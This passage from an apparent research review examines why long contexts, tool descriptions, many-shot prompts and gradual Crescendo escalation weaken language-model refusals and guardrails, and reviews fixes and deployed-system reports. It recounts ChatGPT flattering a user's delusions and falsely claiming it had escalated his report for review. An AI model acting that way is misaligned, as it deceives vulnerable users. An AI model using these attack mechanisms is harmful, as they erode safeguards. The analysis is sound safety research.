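|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
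| Plus descriptions of the tools | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Ordinary chat, padded to about the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Harmless padding reproduced only 6% of the total loss in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 16% in Mistral. But the padding only had to match the length of an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, so the result is weak evidence of how 50,000 tokens of logs would affect these models.

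The main problem seems to be the structured, code-like format that software usually uses to describe tools. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning, Llama's separation recovered from 0.740 to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense left it at 0.776. They suggest that models learned in training to associate this format with taking action.

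They also tested whether the change in activity affects behaviour by measuring how the structured format shifts Llama's activity on harmful requests, then subtracting that shift while the model wrote its answer. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice the shift made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. The changes in refusals and tool calls support a causal role for the shift, although subtracting a random shift of the same size would have been a useful control.

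*Behavior Beyond Text* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the refusal score alone. The score fell when tools were present in four of five open models, and in all five a low score predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well. But restoring the score to its level in chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, but nearly always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The researchers restored the score at a single layer, which may understate its importance, but most of the link between low scores and unsafe calls is still only a correlation.

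### Attention to the harmful part

Researchers can test for dilution more directly by examining attention weights, which determine how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one.

Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six of the guardrails from their LongGuard study. As Wikipedia filler lengthened the inputs from the shortest to the longest, total attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level. The guardrails' internal signal for the verdict "unsafe" also weakened. When copies of the harmful text filled the same length, attention to it didn't fall.

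To test whether falling attention to the harmful text causes detection to fall or merely accompanies it, Chen and colleagues increased that attention eightfold in the 5% of attention components that picked out the text most consistently. Detection rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen components did not help. Completely hiding the filler raised detection by 22.5 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%. Lost attention is therefore a cause of the failures, but increasing it in these components recovered only a small part of the lost detection.

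The same pattern appears in at least one attack on a chat model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that Qwen3-14B paid less attention to a harmful request as harmless reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that harmless text chosen for an attack can weaken refusal in the same way as harmless text that is there by accident.

### When a harmful answer looks harmless

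Escalation seems to work differently. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five conversations in which Crescendo, the gradual escalation attack, had succeeded. They used Llama-3-8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text.

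They first trained a small classifier on single-turn examples to tell harmful from harmless answers by the model's internal activity. It was more than 99% accurate on examples left out of its training. Then they fed the model the final harmful answer from each conversation, keeping its wording fixed and varying how many of the preceding turns they included.

The classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more turns were included, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the share labelled harmful rose sharply. The answer was the same every time, so the difference must come from the text before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in the conversation lacks an obviously harmful context, so the model never reaches the internal state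 in which it would refuse.

They also tested how much the model's earlier replies contribute. Hiding these replies made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message changed almost nothing. An earlier concession can therefore have an effect, but apparently not because the model recognises it as its own.

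The experiment has no neutral conversation of the same length, so some of the change could come from having earlier turns, whatever their content. The classifier was trained only on single-turn examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be detecting some other difference between those and the longer conversations. Because all five attacks succeeded, the experiment can't show whether failed attacks look different inside the model.

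Circuit breakers resisted a range of short attacks, but that resistance clearly did not carry over to Crescendo, a long one. Earlier work had found that this defence cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time without circuit breakers and 54.2% with them. With at most 200 conversations per model, even that ten-point difference is only borderline significant.

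### Filler and pressure in the same model

Nobody appears to have run neutral filler and an escalating conversation through the same model and compared the refusal scores. In *ALTSTEER*, one harmless exchange barely reduced the refusal signal. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations built to obtain harmful answers moved models steadily away from refusal-related activity, with some abrupt shifts. These measurements are hard to combine because the two studies used different signals and very different amounts of text.

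The closest comparison, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), uses a different internal measure. The researchers had three open models play hundreds of characters and compared the models' average activity in those roles with their activity as an ordinary assistant. The difference gives a direction along which the researchers could track how far a model had drifted from its usual role. They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects.

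All three models stayed close to their usual role when they helped with code or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody had designed these to get harmful answers. Fifteen turns alone were therefore not enough to move the models much. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close a model was to its usual role, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from its previous position. This doesn't fit well with a gradual wearing down, though the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far.

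When the researchers assigned a model a character in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, harmful answers were more common the further the model had drifted from its usual role (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). They also tried activation capping, which keeps the model's internal activity from falling below a level typical of the assistant role. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on attacks that assign the model a persona, without lowering its scores on ability tests. The drift is therefore probably a cause of some failures, but those attacks were mostly short, and therapy-like conversations have little in common with server logs.

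### Fixes as tests of the cause

A fix that targets one suspected cause can show whether two failures share that cause. The most detailed attempt to defend against many-shot attacks is in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which tested two changes on Llama-3.1-8B. The first stripped out the special markers that separate a user's words from the model's, so that an attacker could use only imitations of them. The second trained the model further on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal.

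These are the shares of answers that a judge model found appropriate after 48 examples of bad behaviour (28 in the third row):

| Attack | No fix | Markers removed | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Getting the model to insult the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

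Removing the markers nearly eliminated the attack on harmful requests, which suggests that many-shot prompts work partly because the examples look like real turns of a conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery offer the less encouraging explanation that this small model couldn't make sense of the imitation markers. A stronger model might understand them. This fix also has no obvious use against escalation, where the model writes its own replies and there are no false markers to remove.

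Ackerman and Panickssery's results contradict those of Anil and colleagues, who found that training delayed many-shot attacks without changing how quickly further examples weakened resistance. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, training substantially slowed this weakening, and on three of the four sets, more examples no longer made the bad answer more likely. They attribute this to the imitation markers in their training examples.

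On the first set, the curve still sloped the wrong way, and they estimate that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and tested nothing longer. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 128,000 tokens, so someone could check the estimate.

The training did little damage to ordinary use. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it learned a new task from examples as well as before. In long ordinary conversations, both versions gave appropriate answers, but a judge preferred the original's answer 53% of the time and the retrained model's 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this preference to a change in style. They didn't test whether the retrained model still refuses a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless text.

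Chen and colleagues tested a fix for guardrails on both kinds of long context. They split each input into pieces of at most 512 words, checked each piece separately, and flagged the whole input if any piece looked unsafe. They chose the settings using only Wikipedia filler, then applied them unchanged to many-shot prompts and to Shah and colleagues' attacks with related harmless text. Average detection rose from 73.6% to 100% on the many-shot prompts and from 65.0% to 81.3% on Shah and colleagues' attacks.

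The second improvement is better evidence of a shared cause because those attacks, like the filler, surround a harmful request with harmless text. A many-shot prompt contains harmful text throughout, so a guardrail that checks it in pieces has many chances to detect some. One guardrail also distorts the many-shot average, because the examples made 88.1% of its outputs unreadable. Without that guardrail, the average before the fix was about 86%. Neither test can measure false alarms, because every input was harmful, but another test that included harmless inputs showed an overall improvement.

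Pan and colleagues used their finding about tool descriptions to build a fix called SafeKeep. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, then runs the task with the original descriptions only if it finds the request safe. Averaged over four models, refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The average was 45.0% when the judging step kept the structured format, so switching to plain text added 25.6 percentage points beyond the effect of a separate check. The published accuracy figures imply that the share of harmless tasks handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%. SafeKeep addresses tool format rather than length, and Pan and colleagues didn't test it on long histories, either harmless ones or ones built to wear down refusals.

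Across these studies and the earlier ones on restating a request or rule, the fixes have had the following tests:

| Fix | Harmful request or broken rule after harmless length | After constructed length |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the request or rule | Helped agents | No test |
| Circuit breakers | No test | Helped little against escalation |
| Marker removal and many-shot training | No test | Worked up to 48 examples, no test on escalation |
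| Checking the input in pieces (guardrails) | Helped | Helped, no test on escalation |
| Plain-text tool descriptions | No test | No test |
| Activation capping | Individual conversations only | Individual conversations only |

More reasoning has also helped with requests hidden in filler and with many-shot arithmetic, but in different models and on different tasks.

The evidence, which is strongest for guardrails, suggests that harmless text around a harmful request weakens safety for the same reason whether the text is there by accident or by design. No attempted fix has yet linked the effect of harmless length to that of escalation. The missing experiment is a comparison between a staged conversation and an equally long neutral one. It could also measure the refusal score after each conversation, then restore both scores to their short-prompt level. If the staged conversation lowered the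 score much more, or if restoring the score brought back refusals in only one conversation, a model's resistance to neutral text would be a poor reason to expect resistance to escalation.

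## Reports from long conversations in deployed systems

Chatbots sometimes stop behaving safely over hours or weeks of conversation with people who aren't trying to attack them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points a user who mentions suicide to a hotline, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

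A developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so the failure is probably real. But the statement doesn't include a failure rate or the conversation length at which failures begin. Long conversations may also fail more often just because they contain more replies. At a constant risk of 0.1% per reply, a conversation with 2,000 replies would contain at least one bad reply about 86% of the time. The suicide example therefore doesn't show whether safety degraded as the conversation grew longer.

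### A million words with ChatGPT

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, used with his permission. The transcripts cover nearly a month in spring 2025 and run to over a million words. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet's security, and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. It also urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

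Refusal rates and attack success rates would miss most of this. Brooks wasn't asking for anything like ransomware, and the safe response was to disagree with him. His case is therefore only indirect evidence about refusals, but disagreeing is also a safe behaviour that a long conversation might weaken.

Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tooling repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company had a way to detect the problem. The flags are evidence that the replies were bad, but they don't show that the conversation's length was the cause. Testing this would require comparing the rate of flags early and late in the transcripts, and doing the same for equally long conversations about a harmless topic such as cooking.

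Some of ChatGPT's worst replies came at the end of the conversation, when Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it. ChatGPT claimed that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI and had manually triggered a review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. The preceding month of conversation may not have caused these false claims, because a chatbot can misdescribe its own features in its first reply. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

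The million words also weren't one context. At the rates Anthropic gives for its Claude models, they would come to between 1.3 and 1.8 million tokens, more than even a million-token window holds, so no single reply could have drawn on all of them. The beliefs probably persisted through the most recent messages, anything ChatGPT's memory feature had stored, and Brooks himself, who could bring them up again whenever older text dropped out. A test that gives a model one long document doesn't include a user who keeps bringing earlier ideas back.

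### Harmless intent and harmful content

Brooks's conversation falls between a harmless long context and one built to wear down refusals. Nobody arranged it to change ChatGPT's behaviour, but its content contributed to the danger. Each reply that praised a discovery became part of the context for the next question. These replies resembled the invented examples in a many-shot attack, except that ChatGPT actually wrote them and they built up without anyone planning it.

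An ordinary user can do by accident some of what an adaptive attacker does on purpose. Someone who gets a cautious answer may rephrase the question, and someone who gets an encouraging answer tends to continue. After a few weeks, the conversation consists largely of lines of thought that got encouraging answers. This may not fully explain Brooks's case, because he also questioned what ChatGPT told him. When he doubted that it had escalated his report, he asked if it was telling the truth, and it replied that it was.

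A developer can't assume that server logs represent the conversations of every user who means no harm. Testing a model with server logs shows whether it stays safe amid irrelevant text, but a person in distress writes things that bear directly on what the model should do next. This is consistent with *The Assistant Axis*, which found drift in therapy-like conversations.

A competing explanation doesn't involve conversation length. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, or might treat the claim as play, and could reinforce the belief by exploring it. This could happen in the first reply. If ChatGPT would have responded to Brooks's claims in the same way on the first day, a short test could have found the weakness.

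### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI later updated GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company reported that the share of suitable responses in conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a second set of changes, made in May 2026. One is "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within one conversation. It reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

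OpenAI gives neither the starting rates nor the lengths of these conversations, but the 50% improvement limits what the starting rate could have been. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it started at no more than 67%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it started at no more than 50%. Either way, the earlier version failed in at least a third of the test conversations. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of over 95% for an earlier model, unless the two tests differed greatly in difficulty. They probably did, since OpenAI describes the 2026 tests as challenging cases. Reliability figures for long conversations are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the conversations.

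The 2026 changes also address a somewhat different failure. In the company's 2025 example, a model behaves well at first and badly later. The 2026 work deals with requests that look ordinary until the model connects them with something the user wrote earlier. A model can miss that connection because it makes too little use of the conversation, whereas Brooks may have suffered from a model that was too strongly influenced by its own earlier replies. Making a model pay more attention to earlier messages could help it make the connection without reducing the influence of its own replies.

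The summaries resemble the stored rules that helped agents in Shen and colleagues' study, because they put a relevant fact from the past next to the new request. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI limits them to acute risks such as suicide and violence, so a user with Brooks's beliefs might never trigger one.

### Long conversations in the system cards

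When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has at least four tests that bear on the difference between ordinary and adversarial conversations:

| Test | Source of the conversation | Does the other side adapt? | Length given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Based on difficult conversations from real use | No, the set is fixed | None |
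| Hidden signs of self-harm or violence | Designed to mimic high-risk situations | Not stated | None |
| Static jailbreaks | Attacker models wrote the prompts | No, the set is fixed | None |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers talk to the model being tested | Yes | "Multiple turns", no number |

OpenAI reports these results separately, so we can check whether they rise and fall together. None of the tests consists only of long, harmless conversations. The Production Benchmarks come closest because they are based on real use, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 calls the version used for that model "highly multiturn". But OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and some of the users may have been trying to get harmful help.

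GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Production Benchmarks, and it resisted both kinds of jailbreak better than earlier models. Safety in ordinary use and under attack improved together, which seems to support the weak form of the inference, but part of the improvement may come from how OpenAI built the tests. It filled the Production Benchmarks with cases that existing models got wrong, and it had attacker models write the static jailbreaks to defeat past GPT models. A new model would tend to beat the old ones on both tests even if it were no safer overall, because it would fail on different cases.

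The multi-turn test is less open to this objection, because its attackers respond to whatever model they face. It is also strict, since a model given $n$ attacks passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra's improvement is therefore decent evidence that resistance to one kind of attack can carry over to another, but not that safety in long, harmless contexts carries over to attacks.

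Even the test that seems closest to Brooks's situation is adversarial, at least in name. The contents pages of OpenAI's Astra card and of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, list mental health benchmarks with "adversarial user simulations". A simulated user who deliberately pushes a model towards a bad answer may behave quite differently from a person who sincerely believes in a discovery and wants to hear more. No heading in the first nine sections of the Astra card mentions a test that places a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless text.

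Anthropic also tests single requests and conversations separately. Its September 2026 evaluation covered Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but without some of the safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing. So behaviour in short and long exchanges can change by different amounts between versions. Anthropic's summary doesn't report the effects of harmless length and pressure separately, so it's unclear which of the two the multi-turn result reflects.

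OpenAI's November models also suggest that a model can get worse on one measure of safety while staying about the same on others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from their system card that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, many of which simulated agent work. But their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

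### Dramatic cases and missing comparisons

Reports from real use have an advantage over system cards because they cover the whole product. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks and jailbreak tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that the classifiers among those safeguards had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the November card that Mowshowitz discusses reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

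However, the cases that become public are far from a random sample. Adler learned of Brooks through a *New York Times* reporter who had already profiled him. OpenAI refers to hundreds of millions of safe interactions every day. If one in ten million of 300 million daily interactions went badly wrong, there would be 30 such cases a day, more than enough to supply newspapers with stories. Yet a test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly find none. Readers can't tell from the stories alone whether the rate is that low or a hundred times higher.

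Long conversations are also a selected sample. If ChatGPT had firmly contradicted Brooks on the first day, he might have stopped talking to it, and there would be no million-word transcript. If people stay longer with a chatbot that agrees with them, long conversations will contain more agreement than short ones, even if length has no effect on the model. People in distress may also talk for longer, and their messages are harder to answer well.

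An experiment could remove much of this selection by taking a message from late in a transcript like Brooks's and sending it to a model three times: on its own, after the preceding 50,000 tokens of the real conversation, and after 50,000 tokens of neutral conversation. The message would have to make sense without its history. The content of the real conversation would be to blame if the model agreed with a delusion only after that conversation, and length would be to blame if it also agreed after the neutral one but not when the message was sent alone.

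Such an experiment would need to run on current models, because the products in these reports change quickly and a failure rate measured in the field last spring may come from a system that is no longer available. By the time Adler published his analysis in October 2025, GPT-5 had replaced the default model that Brooks had used. Later releases have come even faster. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, dated between May 19 and September 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors to the 5.1 models about two months after their evaluation.

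Developers can turn failures found in use into tests for later models. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, then restored access under monitoring. A developer could similarly replay parts of a transcript like Brooks's to each new model before release.
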